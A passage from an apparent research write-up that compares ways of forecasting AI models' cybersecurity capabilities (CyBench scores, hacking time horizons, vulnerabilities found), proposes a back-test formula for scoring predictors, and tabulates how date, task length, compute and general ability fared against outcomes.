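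Dean (2025) did extend the trend and came much closer. *Security Forecast*, Dean's supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, fitted an S-shaped curve to past CyBench scores and predicted 80% for December 2025. The comparison somewhat favours Dean. The forecast dates from April 2025, so it could draw on a few more months of results than the survey's starting scores. It was also about the best model inside any company, with up to ten submissions per task, whereas the 82% is a public score. Still, the forecast was close to a plain extrapolation by date, and it beat the median judgement of several hundred interested people.

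Dean also forecast a hacking horizon of 50 minutes for December 2025 and five hours for December 2026, up from ten minutes in late 2024. These forecasts imply doubling times of about 5.2 and then 4.6 months, close to what Lyptus and AISI later measured for recent models. The forecast horizons themselves can't be checked, because Dean defined them by what a team of five top professionals could do in that time, and nobody has measured that.

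There is less to score in other published work. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, nine forecasters gave an estimate of 82.6%. That is almost exactly right, but it is their latest estimate, and they may have made it when the answer was nearly known. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated scores on three security benchmarks, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with the real scores. But correlation ignores constant errors, so a panel that guessed 20 points too low every time would still get a perfect 1. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much harm would follow from given benchmark scores, not what the scores would be.

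None of these forecasts concerns the number of new vulnerabilities that a model would find in real software.

### A back-test others could run

The cases above are too few and too different from each other to rank the predictors with any confidence. Researchers could instead back-test the predictors on existing models. They would have every model search the same current programs with the same scaffold and token budget, as in the cleaner measure described earlier, and count the distinct flaws each one confirmed.

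For each model in order of release, the researchers would then pretend not to know its result and forecast it from earlier models only. If *V* is the number of flaws found, *d* the release date and *x* the predictor, the forecast comes from fitting

$$\log V = a + b\,d + c\,x$$

The same fit without *x* is the plain extrapolation by date. With *E* as the average error in log *V*, the predictor's skill is

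$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{with } x}}{E_{\text{date only}}}$$

A score of zero means the predictor did not improve the forecast, and a negative score means it made the forecast worse. In the reconstructed forecast for Mythos, using the horizon gave a rise of about 1.6-fold and using the date gave 1.8-fold. The actual rise was 2.3-fold, so *S* would be about −0.5. A single case is very little evidence of which predictor is better.

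A fair test would use the value of *x* that was public on the model's release date, and would forecast from the date if no value was public yet. Otherwise, horizons that METR published months late would get credit for forecasts nobody could have made from them at the time. The general score should leave out security benchmarks, and METR's horizon should leave out its cybersecurity tasks. A separate round should test breadth and spending by having each model search a tenth of the code, then all of it, and then all of it with ten times the tokens.

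The researchers should also pair models released within 60 days of each other and count how often each predictor correctly picks the one that found more vulnerabilities. They would need about 25 independent pairs, or 50 models, to distinguish a predictor that is right three times out of four from chance. METR has published time horizons for far fewer recent models than that, so many of the pairs would have to come from open-weight models whose horizons someone would first need to measure.

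Until someone does this, general ability has a slightly better record than task length, mostly because scores are available sooner, and neither has clearly beaten the calendar:

| Predictor | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Date alone | AISI's 80% hacking horizon, April 2026 | About three times too low |
| Date alone | Mild crashes, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Forecast 1.8-fold, actual 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold |
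| Date alone | CyBench, end of 2025 | Forecast 80%, actual 82%, on slightly different terms |
| Task length | Mild crashes, Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Forecast 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold, no better than the date |
| Task length | Firefox exploits, same models | Far too low |
| Task length | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day | Implied a twofold gap, hacking horizons almost equal |
| Task length, from AISI's separate tasks | GLM-5.2 on the 32-step range | Implied a match with Opus 4.6, reached only Opus 4.5's level |
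| Task length | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | No usable horizon in time |
| Code-reading breadth | Mild crashes with the same entry points | Implied no change, actual rise over twofold |
| Computing spent | AISI's horizon with 20 times the tokens | Right direction, about three times too high |
| Computing spent | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Wrong direction, since successes became cheaper |
| General ability | METR's horizon for Mythos Preview | Forecast 16 hours, measured at least 16, no better than the date |
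| General ability | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Implied a small gap, correct |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | One score can't give two different lags |
| Median of 421 forecasters | CyBench, end of 2025 | Forecast 62%, actual 82% |
| Anthropic's own estimate | Time for a rival to match Mythos Preview | Forecast 6 to 18 months, about three weeks on AISI's tests, longer on exploits |
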